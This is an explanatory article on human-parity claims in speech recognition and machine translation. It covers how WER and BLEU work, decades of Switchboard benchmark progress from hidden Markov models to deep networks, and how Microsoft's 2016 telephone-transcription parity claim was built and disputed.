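# Human-Parity Claims in Speech Recognition and Machine Translation

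## What does it mean to transcribe or translate as well as a person?

Automatic speech recognition uses a computer to turn recorded speech into written words, and machine translation uses one to turn text in one language into another. Researchers have worked on both for decades, and for most of that time trained people did either job so much better than computers that few people needed a precise way to compare the two. That changed in the second half of the 2010s, when Microsoft announced that its systems had reached human parity, meaning that they did as well as a stated group of people on a stated test. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported that Microsoft's system made slightly fewer errors than professional transcribers on English telephone calls. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*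 (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that judges scored the system's translations no differently from those of professional translators. Other researchers disputed both claims, and much of the dispute concerned what the Microsoft teams had measured and which people they had compared their systems with.

### Counting the errors in a transcript

The standard measure of a transcript is word error rate (WER). A scoring program lines the transcript up with a reference, which is a human transcript that serves as the correct answer, and finds the smallest number of one-word changes that separate them. A change can be a substitution (one word in place of another), a deletion (a word missing from the transcript) or an insertion (a word that the reference lacks). If S, D and I are the numbers of each, and N is the number of words in the reference, then

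WER = (S + D + I) / N

A transcript that matches the reference exactly has a word error rate of 0%. The rate has no upper limit because a transcript can contain any number of extra words. The same formula works for people and machines, so a test of parity in speech looks simple. Researchers hire transcribers, score their work against the reference, and use their error rate as the human baseline to compare with the machine's.

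Suppose a nurse says, "The doctor said do not take these tablets with milk." A human transcriber types "those" instead of "these", which is one substitution in ten words, so the word error rate (WER) is 10%. A machine's only error is omitting "not", which is one deletion, so its WER is also 10%. The two are at parity by this measure, but a patient who followed the machine's transcript would take the tablets with milk, against the doctor's instructions.

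Real systems make errors of this kind. *SMART* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a recorded talk in which the speaker says "you have not changed the story". One commercial system dropped the "not" and had a WER of 8.33% for the utterance. Another kept it but added "uh, well" at the start, and had a WER of 16.67%. Counting only the errors that altered the meaning also reversed the two systems' overall ranking. The one with the lower overall error rate (9.64% against 11.13%) had slightly more of these errors (3.60% against 3.42%). A language model judged which errors altered the meaning, although it agreed well with human annotators on a sample.

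The gap between errors and their consequences is easier to see in medicine, because clinicians can say what they would have misunderstood. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) asked two clinicians to compare correct and automatic transcripts of what patients had said, and to rate how far each discrepancy would have changed their view of the patient's condition. WER correlated poorly with the ratings. The clinicians agreed on only 79% of cases before they met to settle their differences, so it isn't always clear which errors matter either.

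Most recognition errors probably do little harm. *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026) estimates that 53% to 68% of the remaining error leaves the meaning intact, depending on the kind of speech. That estimate relies on numerical representations of sentences, and it may be somewhat high because, as Ellis and colleagues warn, such similarity scores can miss a reversed negation. Even so, two transcripts with the same WER can differ a good deal in usefulness, and a parity claim based on WER alone misses that difference.

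### One right transcript, many right translations

When Microsoft announced its translation result, it said that speech recognition is easier to check because the ideal transcript is the same for a person and a machine, whereas two fluent translators may word a sentence differently without either being wrong. This is roughly true, since two careful people who listen to a clear recording will write down mostly the same words.

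Transcribers may differ over what belongs in a transcript. A verbatim transcript keeps every "um", repetition and false start, while a cleaned-up one gives only what the speaker meant to say. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger, 2026) compared transcripts of both kinds for the same audio. The two versions contained the same content words, yet scoring one against the other produced a word error rate (WER) of 3.7% on TED talks and 12.1% on recorded meetings. OpenAI's Whisper system scored 5.7% or 7.3% on the talks, depending on which transcript was the reference, although it missed about 3.8% of the intended words either way.

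One remedy is to accept either style. McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*, did this for 16 hours of podcasts. OpenAI's commercial service had a WER of 11.21% against the verbatim reference, 9.62% against the cleaned-up one, and 5.45% when each passage was scored against the closer of the two. The last figure may be a little too low, since the method also accepts mixtures of the two transcripts that no person wrote. The choice of style can also change which system looks best on stuttered speech. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, tested 11 systems on such speech and found that the ranking depended on the reference.

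These differences are large compared with the margins in the 2016 claim, where the machine led the transcribers by 0.1 percentage points on one set of calls and 0.3 on the other. A transcriber who follows one style guide will appear to make errors when scored against a reference that follows another, even if both transcribers heard every word correctly.

Translation allows far more variation than transcription. Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, tried to measure this variation by having annotators write the acceptable English versions of 204 Arabic and Chinese sentences, phrase by phrase. They illustrate it with the Spanish for "the Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi". The office can be "prime minister", "PM", "premier" or "head of government". The country can come before it ("the Italian premier") or after it ("the premier of Italy"). The first name is optional, and the annotators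 allowed three ways of arranging the name and the title. These choices give 4 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 versions of one short phrase, and the total multiplies with each further phrase in the sentence.

For sentences averaging 24 words, the annotators' combined work produced a median of more than 20 billion translations per sentence. Even these collections often lacked translations that other people had produced independently. Turning such a translation into the nearest one in the collection took changes equal to 19% of its length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of those changes were trivial, such as an optional "the" or a variant spelling. Dreyer and Marcu called the result "somewhat disappointing".

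### Why a word-matching score cannot settle parity in translation

Researchers nevertheless needed a quick automatic score for translation, and for many years the usual one was BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002. It measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. Let p₁ be the proportion of the translation's single words that also occur in the reference, p₂ the proportion of its two-word sequences, and so on up to four. Then

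BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, is less than 1 if the translation is shorter than the reference and 1 otherwise. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

Take the invented reference "The company closed the factory late last year", and compare two candidate translations with it.

| Candidate | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm shut its plant at the end of last year | 4/11 | 1/10 | 0/9 | 0/8 | 0 |
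| The company opened the factory late last year | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 59 |

The first candidate is correct but scores zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. The second has the opposite meaning and scores 59. In practice, researchers pool the counts over a whole test set, so a zero score is rare, but good translations still lose points whenever their wording differs from the reference.

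Dreyer and Marcu scored human translations from Arabic as if a machine had produced them. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the human translations averaged about 40 by BLEU with a single reference, and the machine translations about 31. Human raters scored the same two groups at about 95 and 50. The gap of about 45 points in the human ratings was therefore only about nine points in BLEU, and a machine could make up most of those nine by imitating the wording of the reference.

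Hassan and colleagues encountered the problem in their own evaluation. They used a test from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, which supplies an official reference. Measured against that reference, Google's online service had a BLEU score of 33.56 and Microsoft's best system only 28.07, but human judges scored Google's output lowest of the nine sets of translations they saw. With a fresh human translation as the reference, Google's score fell to 17.70 and Microsoft's to 20.70, which reversed their order. One likely reason is that crowd workers who produce references often start from online machine translation, as Hassan and colleagues had observed, and a reference made that way would favour the service it came from. They concluded that comparison with a reference is nearly useless for translations of human or near-human quality, so they had people judge the translations instead.

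### The two definitions of 2018

Hassan and colleagues offered two definitions of parity. Under the first, a machine achieves parity if a bilingual person judges its translation to be equivalent in quality to a human one. Under the second, it achieves parity on a test set if the scores people give its translations show no statistically significant difference from the scores they give the corresponding human translations. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

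They adopted the second definition and applied it by direct assessment, a method in which a judge scores one translation at a time from 0 to 100. The judge saw a Chinese sentence with an English translation and moved a slider to show how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. Some judges are stricter than others, so the team converted each score into its distance from that judge's average, in standard deviations. They then averaged the converted scores for each system and compared systems with a rank-sum test, which checks whether one system's scores tend to be higher than another's in a combined ranking.

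The second definition is easier to test, but it requires less than the first may seem to. Average scores can be equal even when the machine does worse on some sentences and better on others, and a test with too few judgments may miss a real difference.

Hassan and colleagues caution that a tie does not show that the machine outperforms people. Their result holds for one test set and one set of human translations, and it does not automatically carry over to other subjects or languages. They also say that parity does not mean the system makes no errors. When they checked 500 of its sentences, they found wrong words in 7.64% and missing words in 5.46%. Microsoft had made the same point about speech in 2016, under the heading "Parity, not perfection". It used a simpler rule for speech, which was that the system should make no more errors than professional transcribers did.

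### The choices behind a parity claim

Anyone who claims parity has to choose the people to compare the system with, the material, the judges, the measure and the statistical test. The two Microsoft teams made the following choices.

| Choice | Speech, 2016 | Translation, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Professional transcribers at a commercial vendor, with a second listener to correct errors | A vendor's translators, working without online translation engines |
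| Material | Switchboard (calls between strangers on set topics) and CallHome (calls between friends and relatives) | About 2,000 sentences of news in Chinese |
| Judges | None; a program compared each transcript with a reference | Bilingual crowd workers |
| Measure | WER | Accuracy from 0 to 100, one sentence at a time |
| Test for parity | An error rate no higher than the transcribers' | No significant difference in a rank-sum test at the 5% level |

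A different entry in almost any row could have changed the verdict. The 2018 system tied with the translations that Microsoft had ordered but clearly outscored the official WMT reference, which was also translated by humans. Whether it matched or beat human translators therefore depended on which translations it was compared with. The test material matters as much. The transcribers whom Xiong and colleagues measured made almost twice as many errors on CallHome as on Switchboard, so there was no single human error rate on telephone speech for a machine to match.

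The choice of judges affects which errors are noticed. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (*Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, 2018) distinguish adequacy (faithfulness to the source), which bilingual people usually assess, from fluency, which people can assess knowing only the target language. A judge who reads only the English translation may miss an omitted fact, while one who also sees the Chinese source may forgive an awkward sentence because its meaning is clear. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (*Attaining the Unattainable?*, 2018) objected that the Microsoft evaluation had not considered the judges' skill as translators, the sentences surrounding the one being judged, or the text's original language.

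Judges tend to agree more when they rank two translations side by side than when they score each separately, but a ranking does not show how far apart the two are. Whether an uncertain result supports parity depends on the statistical test. Under the 2018 rule, a result too uncertain to separate machine from human counted in favour of parity, whereas a rule that required evidence that any gap was small would have treated it as inconclusive.

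## How did speech recognition errors fall over the decades?

The first attempts to transcribe Switchboard calls by computer, in the early 1990s, had word error rates (WERs) of more than 80%, according to *Progress in Recognizing Conversational Telephone Speech*, by Peskin, Gillick and colleagues. Microsoft's 2016 system had a WER of 5.8%. Error rates are well documented for much of the time between because the US government paid for a large part of the research and tested the results. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded the collections of recordings. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave competing laboratories the same recordings to transcribe and scored their transcripts with the same software.

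### From read sentences to telephone calls

The tests started with easy material. In the late 1980s, laboratories worked on Resource Management, a set of artificial sentences with a 1,000-word vocabulary and a tightly controlled grammar. *DARPA February 1992 Pilot Corpus CSR "Dry Run" Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, 1992) recounts that they spent several years on this task and on spoken enquiries about air travel before DARPA moved on to a much larger collection based on the *Wall Street Journal*. Speakers recorded this collection by reading newspaper text aloud, so they rarely hesitated or changed their minds mid-sentence.

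According to Gales and Young's *The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition* (2008), recognisers could take dictation from any speaker with reasonable accuracy by the mid-1990s. But Lippmann's *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (1997) found that machines still often made more than ten times as many errors as humans, even on clear recordings of read speech.

Broadcast news, which mixes prepared and unprepared speech, came next. NIST's *Benchmark Tests* (2007) lists evaluations on news from 1996 to 1999 and on telephone conversation from 1997 to 2001. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the lowest WER on news fell from 16.2% in 1997 to 13.5% in 1998. This was a fall of 2.7 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 17% (2.7 divided by 16.2). Relative reductions are more useful for comparing tasks, since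 2.7 points would be a small gain for a system with a WER of 50% and a very large one for a system at 5%. The chart of the record from 1988 to 2003 in NIST's *Speech to Text* uses a logarithmic scale (1%, 10%, 100%), so equal relative reductions cover equal distances.

Telephone conversation was much harder to recognize than news because speakers interrupt themselves, slur words and talk informally over a poor line. The results below come from ISIP, a speech research group at Mississippi State University, and from NIST (2000).

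| Test | Material | Lowest WER of a single system |
|---|---|---|
| April 1995 | Switchboard | 43% |
| Autumn 1997 | Switchboard-II, a later collection | 35.1% |
| Autumn 1997 | CallHome | 53.7% |
| Autumn 1997 | Switchboard-II and CallHome together | 44.9% |
| March 2000 | Switchboard and CallHome together | 25.4% |

The error rate fell by 43% in the two and a half years between the last two rows, but much of that fall probably came from easier recordings. Dragon Systems, the software company where Peskin and colleagues worked, had a WER of 48.9% in the 1997 test. When NIST scored Dragon's 1998 system on the March 2000 recordings, its WER was 30.0%. A year of development is unlikely to explain such a large difference. On the same 2000 recordings, the best new system, from Cambridge University, made 15% fewer errors than Dragon's 1998 system.

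Even the Cambridge system was far from practical use. According to a slide ISIP prepared in 2000, the highest acceptable WER was 10%, and error rates in the field were typically two to four times those in an evaluation.

### How the older recogniser worked

Almost every system in these tests had the same basic design, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and IBM developed in the 1970s. Gales and Young describe it in detail.

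The program first cuts the recording into overlapping frames, each about 25 milliseconds long, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds. It reduces each frame to a list of about 40 numbers, called sound features, which describe how the sound's energy is spread across low and high frequencies and how that spread is changing. Two seconds of speech become about 200 such lists.

The recogniser must then connect these numbers to the basic sounds of the language, called phones. English has about 40, and the word "bat" contains three of them. A hidden Markov model represents each phone as a short chain of states, usually three, which correspond roughly to its beginning, middle and end. At every 10-millisecond step, the model has one probability of staying in the same state and another of moving to the next. The same model can therefore fit a vowel whether a speaker says it quickly or slowly.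 The states are "hidden" because the recording contains only the sound, and the program must infer which state produced it.

A phone also sounds different depending on its neighbours. "Mood" and "cool" have the same vowel in the dictionary, but the surrounding consonants change how people pronounce it. Designers therefore built a separate model of each phone for every pair of neighbours. With 40 phones this gives 40 × 40 × 40 = 64,000 models, far too many to estimate from the available recordings, so similar states shared their parameters. This left a large system with 1,000 to 10,000 distinct states.

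Each state needs a formula for how likely it is to produce a given set of sound features. The usual choice was a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions:

p(y | s) = c₁N₁(y) + c₂N₂(y) + … + c_M N_M(y)

Here y is the list of features for one frame, s is the state, each N is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with its own centre and spread, and the weights c add up to 1. One bell curve could not describe a vowel as spoken by men, women and children with different accents, but a sum of 20 or 40 came closer.

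Two further parts turn sounds into sentences. A pronunciation dictionary lists the phones in each word, and a language model gives the probability of a word sequence independently of the recording. For decades the language model was usually an N-gram model, which predicts each word from the N − 1 words before it, based on how often such sequences occur in a large body of text. A trigram model, for example, uses the previous two words.

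Finally, a search program looks for the word sequence W that best explains all the features Y:

best W = the W that maximises p(Y | W) × P(W)

The first factor comes from the hidden Markov models and the dictionary, and the second from the language model. Suppose a caller says "The captain left the ship" with a vowel that fits "sheep" twice as well as "ship". If the language model makes "ship" 100 times as probable as "sheep" after "left the", the combined score for "ship" is 50 times as high. The program cannot try every possible sentence, so it drops unpromising candidates as it goes.

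Developers trained the phone models on recordings with ordinary transcripts, using a procedure called expectation-maximisation that did not require them to mark where each phone began and ended. The procedure starts with identical models for all phones, estimates which frames belong to which states, adjusts the models to fit those frames, and repeats the last two steps until the fit stops improving.

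### Small gains and a slow decade

The recogniser had many parts to improve, and progress came mostly from adding up modest gains. Peskin and colleagues report that about a year of work at Dragon lowered the WER on one set of Switchboard calls from 43.9% to 34.3%, a relative reduction of 22%. Analysing the sound every 10 milliseconds instead of every 20 and redesigning the search for candidate words together cut the WER by 4 percentage points. Nearly tripling the training speech to 170 hours and enlarging the Gaussian mixtures cut it by another 2. Adjusting the models to each caller's voice removed 6% to 7% of the errors, and a larger vocabulary and a language model that also drew on newspaper text brought small further gains.

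Some ideas that seemed promising reduced errors much less. At a 1996 workshop at Johns Hopkins University, three teams tried to model variation in pronunciation, changes in speaking style, and grammatical structure. According to ISIP, each team reduced the WER by about one percentage point, from initial rates between 46% and 55%.

The records for the 2000s are patchier. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* shows that the agency tested recognisers on English telephone calls until 2004, then switched to meetings, so no official series covers telephone speech in the years just before deep networks arrived. Gales and Young wrote in 2008 that the basic framework had not changed significantly for a decade or more, although they considered progress within it steady and significant.

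A rough calculation suggests that progress on telephone calls was slow. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017), a report from IBM, gives the WER on Switchboard as 14% "just a few years ago". In later systems that Microsoft and IBM tested on the March 2000 recordings, the WER on CallHome was often 1.6 to 1.8 times that on Switchboard. If that ratio also held for the 14% system, its WER on the two sets together would have been about 18% to 20%, compared with Cambridge's 25.4% in 2000. Over about 12 years, that is a relative reduction of 2% to 3% a year.

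### What deep networks replaced

Between 2010 and 2012, several laboratories replaced the Gaussian mixtures with deep neural networks but left most of the recogniser unchanged. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and transforms the result. Training adjusts the weights so that the final layer's output is correct more often. A network is deep if it has more than one layer between input and output.

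In the new recognisers, the network received the features of several neighbouring frames at once, typically 11, and estimated the probability that the middle frame belonged to each state of the hidden Markov models. The search needed the reverse quantity, the likelihood of the sound given the state. By Bayes' rule, one can obtain it (up to a constant that does not affect the search) by dividing the network's probability by the overall frequency of the state:

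p(y | s) ∝ P(s | y) / P(s)

The hidden Markov models, dictionary, language model and search could then work as before. Researchers also used the older technology, a Gaussian system, to prepare the training data by labelling each frame with its state. In voice search experiments, more accurate labelling systems produced more accurate networks.

Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, explained why replacing Gaussian mixtures with neural networks helped. The paper presented the shared views of groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. A speaker produces speech by varying a fairly small number of things, such as the position of the tongue and lips, so the sounds fill only a thin, curved region of the space of possible features. Gaussian mixtures describe such regions inefficiently. For example, a simple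 equation can describe the surface of a sphere, but covering it takes a great many bell curves. The usual mixtures also worked best when the input numbers were nearly independent, but the features of neighbouring frames are strongly related. Networks didn't need this independence, so they could use longer stretches of sound.

Researchers already knew about the first of these problems in the 1990s. Peskin and colleagues noted then that the sounds belonging to a single state seemed to vary in only five or six dimensions, although their system described each frame with 24 to 44 numbers. They had begun looking for an alternative to Gaussian mixtures but had no results to report.

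About 20 years earlier, researchers had used neural networks with one hidden layer to predict the states of hidden Markov models, but the gains were too small to displace Gaussian mixtures. Hinton and colleagues attributed this to slow hardware and to training methods that could not handle many layers and large amounts of data.

### How large was the improvement?

Deep networks had an early success with a large vocabulary on voice searches made by phone with Microsoft's Bing. *Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition with Context-Dependent DBN-HMMs* (Dahl, Yu and colleagues, 2011) compared a deep network with a strong Gaussian system. The deep network reduced the share of searches with at least one error from 36.2% to 30.4%, a relative reduction of 16%.

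Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, reported a more striking result on telephone calls. The WER fell from 27.4% to 18.5%, a relative reduction of about a third. The test calls came from NIST's 2003 evaluation, not the 2000 recordings that Microsoft later used for its parity claim. The old and new systems had the same language model and about 300 hours of training speech. The old system used 40 Gaussians for each of 9,304 states, while the new one used a neural network with seven hidden layers of 2,048 units each.

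The 27.4% baseline came from a well-tuned Gaussian system trained to favour correct transcripts over likely mistakes. However, it processed each call only once and did not adapt to the speaker. Laboratories that wanted the lowest error rate processed each call several times, adapted to the speaker and combined several systems. Hinton and colleagues report that such a combination reached 18.6% on the same test after training on 2,000 hours of speech. The network therefore only matched the best older result, though it did so in a single pass with less than a sixth of the training speech.

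A better single Gaussian system also narrows the gap. Li, Zhu and colleagues, from the same Microsoft group, later wrote that the reduction was a quarter, not a third, when the Gaussian system used an additional trained transformation of the sound features. The gap was even smaller on TIMIT, a small collection of read sentences that researchers used to measure errors in phones (individual speech sounds). The best Gaussian system listed by Hinton and colleagues had an error rate of 21.7%, and a comparable deep network had 20.7%, a relative reduction of about 5%.

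The experiments also indicate that most of the new method's gain came from the depth of the network, the use of neighbouring frames, and predicting thousands of context-dependent states instead of a few dozen phones. Pretraining, in which each layer first learned to model the sound features without transcripts, improved the WER on Switchboard by less than one percentage point. Doubling the transcribed speech from 24 to 48 hours raised the accuracy on voice search from 69.6% to 71.7%, while adding untranscribed speech for pretraining made almost no difference.

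### Recurrent and convolutional networks

The networks of 2011 treated each short window of sound separately. Two other designs, both known for years, made better use of the structure of speech. A recurrent network passes information from one frame to the next, so its estimate for a frame can depend on sounds well outside a fixed window. Many systems ran one recurrent network forwards through the recording and another backwards. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors at many points in time and frequency, so it can recognise a pattern that occurs slightly earlier, or at a slightly higher frequency because the speaker has a different voice.

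Xiong and colleagues compared these designs on the Switchboard part of the 2000 test. They first trained each in a basic form, then gave it a numerical summary of the speaker's voice and trained it further to prefer the correct sequence of sounds over competing ones.

| Acoustic model | Basic WER | WER with both additions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain deep network | 13.4% | 10.2% |
| Convolutional network (ResNet) | 11.1% | 8.6% |
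| Convolutional network (LACE) | 10.4% | 8.5% |
| Recurrent network (BLSTM) | 10.3% | 8.9% |

In their basic forms, the newer designs made 17% to 23% fewer errors than the plain network. With both additions, the advantage shrank to 13–17%. Some of the improvements evidently corrected the same errors, so one cannot add up the gains reported in different papers.

Language models also changed. An N-gram model predicts each word from only the last few words, and treats two words as unrelated even if they have similar meanings. A recurrent language model can use all the earlier words in the utterance. It also represents words as lists of numbers, which are similar for words used in similar ways, so training on sentences that contain "Tuesday" can help it predict "Wednesday".

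IBM's figures give an idea of the combined effect. The word error rate on Switchboard fell from 14% to 8.0% by about 2015, a 43% relative reduction, and then to 6.6% in 2016, a further 18%.

### A jump or a steeper slope?

Switching to a deep network changed only one component but cut errors sharply. Seide and colleagues removed about a third of the errors by replacing the acoustic model, whereas Dragon had needed four or five separate improvements to remove 22%. Hinton and colleagues still called the introduction of expectation-maximisation in the 1970s the "biggest single advance".

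The lowest error rates seem to have fallen faster after 2011, but gradually rather than in one sudden drop. The 2011 neural network roughly matched the best combination of Gaussian systems on its test. The large reductions in the lowest WER came over the next few years, as laboratories added training speech, speaker adaptation and better networks. If the fall from 14% to 8.0% took three to five years, errors dropped by 11% to 17% a year. That is several times the estimated rate in the 2000s, but less exceptional compared with the late 1990s, when errors fell by 17% in one year on broadcast news and by about 8% a year on the March 2000 calls.

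The same March 2000 recordings contain about 43,000 words, split almost equally between Switchboard and CallHome. Cambridge's system had a WER of 25.4% on them in 2000, and Microsoft's 2016 system averaged about 8.4% across the two parts. Errors therefore fell by two-thirds in 16 years, or by an average of 6% to 7% a year.

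## What did Microsoft claim about telephone speech in 2016?

Microsoft's speech researchers began a project in December 2015 to match people at transcribing unrehearsed conversation, according to the project's web page, *Human Parity in Speech Recognition*. By September 2016 their system had a word error rate of 6.3% on Switchboard. In October they reported 5.9%, the same rate they had measured for professional transcribers. "We've reached human parity," said Xuedong Huang, the company's chief speech scientist, in Microsoft's announcement. Xiong and colleagues wrote in their technical report that they were the first to report human parity for conversational speech.

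### The test calls

The system and the transcribers both transcribed the recordings that NIST had used in March 2000. These contain 40 calls, 20 from Switchboard and 20 from CallHome, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *2000 HUB5 English Evaluation Transcripts* (2002). For each Switchboard call, an automated operator connected two strangers and announced their topic. In some CallHome calls, a second person joins in at one end. The system treated each end as a single speaker, and its WER was 37.5% and 64.7% on two people who spoke only briefly.

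The Switchboard half is flawed because 36 of its 40 speakers also appear in the calls that laboratories use for training, although NIST chose test calls that had not been released. IBM's researchers suggested that this overlap helped explain why machines did so much better on Switchboard than on CallHome. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017), by two members of the Microsoft team, reports that the system's WER averaged 5.9% for the 36 familiar speakers and 7.5% for the four new ones. The human transcribers, who had no such training, showed almost the same difference, 6.0% against 7.7%, so the four were probably harder to understand. But four speakers are too few to rule out a small advantage for the machine, which could have mattered because the machine and human error rates were so close.

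### How the system chose its words

The system ran acoustic models of four designs on each recording and combined their results. Three of the designs were convolutional networks, with 14, 22 and 49 layers, and the fourth was a recurrent network. Like the deep networks of 2011, all four estimated the states of hidden Markov models.

The team trained most of the models on about 2,000 hours of telephone speech. Training each model would have taken many weeks or months on a single graphics processor, but splitting the work among many processors cut this to between one and three weeks. For some of the recurrent networks, the team added a penalty that made neighbouring units respond more alike, which lowered the WER of one early version on Switchboard from 9.9% to 9.3%.

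People working quickly produced most of the training transcripts. On similar calls, quick transcripts differ from one another by 9.6%, so the finished system was more accurate on Switchboard than much of its training material. This is possible because many human errors are random, and a network trained on millions of words can learn what the transcripts have in common without reproducing each error.

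For every utterance, the recogniser first used an ordinary N-gram language model, with a vocabulary of 30,500 words, to produce up to 500 candidate sentences. Recurrent language models then rescored the candidates. Some predicted each word from the words before it and others from the words after it, and the team added the two scores. The backward models help with a phrase like "the ship sailed", because "sailed" makes "ship" more likely than "sheep", while "the" does little to distinguish them.

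The correct words were usually somewhere in the lists. In *Towards Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, the revised journal version of the report, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2017) calculated that always choosing the best candidate from one model's lists would have given a WER of 2.7% on Switchboard. That model's actual WER was 6.6%, so more than half of its errors came from choosing the wrong candidate.

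In the last step, a program lined up the candidates from the different acoustic models and took a weighted vote on each word. For example, if a caller says "I was there", three models might produce "it was there", "I is there" and "I was here". Every model is wrong, but a simple majority at each position gives the correct sentence. This works only if the models make different mistakes. The team built 15 models. To choose which to combine, it started with the best one and added others that improved the result on a separate set of Switchboard calls.

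The October 2016 figures indicate how much each stage contributed.

| System | WER on Switchboard | WER on CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| One convolutional network (ResNet), N-gram language model | 8.6% | 14.8% |
| The same network with recurrent language models | 6.6% | 12.5% |
| Best single system (two convolutional networks merged), recurrent language models | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| Full combination, N-gram language model | 7.4% | 13.3% |
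| Full combination, recurrent language models | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| Professional transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |

If Microsoft had left out either the recurrent language models or the vote, the machine would have made more errors than the transcribers on both sets of calls, so the parity claim depended on both. The full combination also took a lot of computation. With a graphics processor, each of the newer networks took 1.2 to 1.4 times the length of the recording to produce the first list of candidates, before any rescoring, and the final system needed several of these networks.

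### How Microsoft measured the transcribers

Researchers had long cited a human error rate of 4% for this kind of speech. The figure came from Lippmann's 1997 comparison of people and machines, which cited only a "personal communication" for it, so nobody could check how the unnamed transcribers had worked. Geoffrey Zweig, who managed the Microsoft group, told Business Insider that no one had given the Switchboard test to professionals before. Zweig guessed that this was because a machine close to human accuracy had been "beyond the imagination".

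Microsoft already sent dozens of hours of speech a week to a large commercial vendor, where one person transcribed each recording from scratch and a second listened again and corrected errors. One week, the researchers included the NIST calls without telling the vendor that they were special. The transcribers therefore had no reason to take unusual care, and they had no instructions about how NIST's reference transcripts handled doubtful cases.

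The transcribers heard the same audio as the machine, in short utterances or fragments from one end of the line. This made the work easier because the two callers never talked over each other, but harder because the transcribers did not hear the two sides of the conversation in order. Microsoft's language models did not use earlier utterances either, so the team regarded the conditions as the same for the humans and the machine.

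The recogniser received a numerical summary of each speaker's voice, which the team computed from everything that person said in the call, but the vendor's procedure treated each utterance separately, so the human transcribers had no comparable chance to get used to a voice. Nobody measured how much this difference affected the results. The summaries reduced the errors of most of the acoustic models by 5% to 8%, which is more than the gap between the machine's error rate and the humans'.

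The researchers also favoured the human transcribers by adjusting their transcripts before scoring to remove systematic differences from the reference's conventions. They found these adjustments partly by trial and error on the test itself, which Stolcke and Droppo admitted was effectively "cheating" on the transcribers' behalf.

### A margin of about a dozen words

The figures in the table come from the October 2016 version of the report. The revised version lowers the machine's WER to 5.8% on Switchboard and 11.0% on CallHome, and leaves the human rates unchanged.

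The Switchboard half has a little over 21,000 words, so a WER of 5.9% means roughly 1,250 errors. In the October version, the machine made about a dozen fewer errors there than the transcribers, a difference of about 0.6 per 1,000 words that disappears when the rates are rounded. In the revised version, the gap of 0.1 percentage points is about one error per 1,000 words, or some 21 in all. On CallHome, the gap was two errors per 1,000 words at first and three after the revision.

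Small decisions about scoring could have changed who came out ahead on Switchboard. Five of the machine's errors there came from writing "jeeze" where the reference has "jeez". Another 29 came from writing an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh" where the speaker had only hesitated ("uh"), an error that the human transcribers made four times. The team ran three statistical tests and found no significant difference between machine and human. The evidence was therefore consistent with equal error rates. It did not establish that the machine was better, although the team wrote in the report's abstract that the system "edges past the human benchmark".

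### The first reactions

Microsoft's announcement said its technology "recognizes the words in a conversation as well as a person does". It also acknowledged that the technology still needed work to handle background noise, several people talking and unfamiliar accents, and Zweig told Business Insider that the system was tuned for a good landline connection. Some journalists' summaries did not reflect these limits. Business Insider wrote that Microsoft had built a system "better than a human". Petri's *Microsoft claims “Breakthrough” in Speech Recognition*, a round-up of the coverage, said the researchers claimed "far fewer mistakes". BigDATAwire's *Microsoft Claims Speech Recognition ‘Parity’* stayed closer to the technical report and mostly repeated its figures and explanations.

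Tom's Hardware ended its headline, *Microsoft's Speech Recognition Tech Achieves Human Parity*, with the words "Sort Of" and argued that parity in WER was not true human parity. The machine substituted more words than the transcribers and left out fewer, so its transcript might have been more confusing to read, but the article gave no evidence that it was. The Microsoft team later showed people pairs of transcripts, and the participants could not reliably tell which one a human had made. This result makes an obvious difference in quality unlikely, but it does not show whether the errors harmed the meaning equally.

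Trent Burroughs, a commenter quoted by Petri, called the parity claim "marketing fluff" and distinguished recognising speech from transcribing it. The transcribers' most common error was leaving out the word "I". They may well have heard it, since a busy typist can skip a short word whose absence changes little. Xiong and colleagues suggested that the transcribers might have omitted so many words because they were under pressure to work fast or were reluctant to write down words they were unsure of. If so, part of the human error rate reflects working habits more than how well people understand telephone speech.

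The working conditions matter for the same reason. A company deciding whether to replace a transcription service with software can sensibly compare the software with the service's ordinary output, but that output is a poor guide to how accurate people can be when they take more care. In 2016, Xiong and colleagues described their figures as an indication of the error rate of a trained professional doing "industry-standard" work. The announcement's opening claim about "a person" omitted that qualification. The technical report also cited a study of similar calls in which very careful transcripts differed by only 4.1% to 4.5%, so its readers could already see that more effort might produce a lower human error rate.

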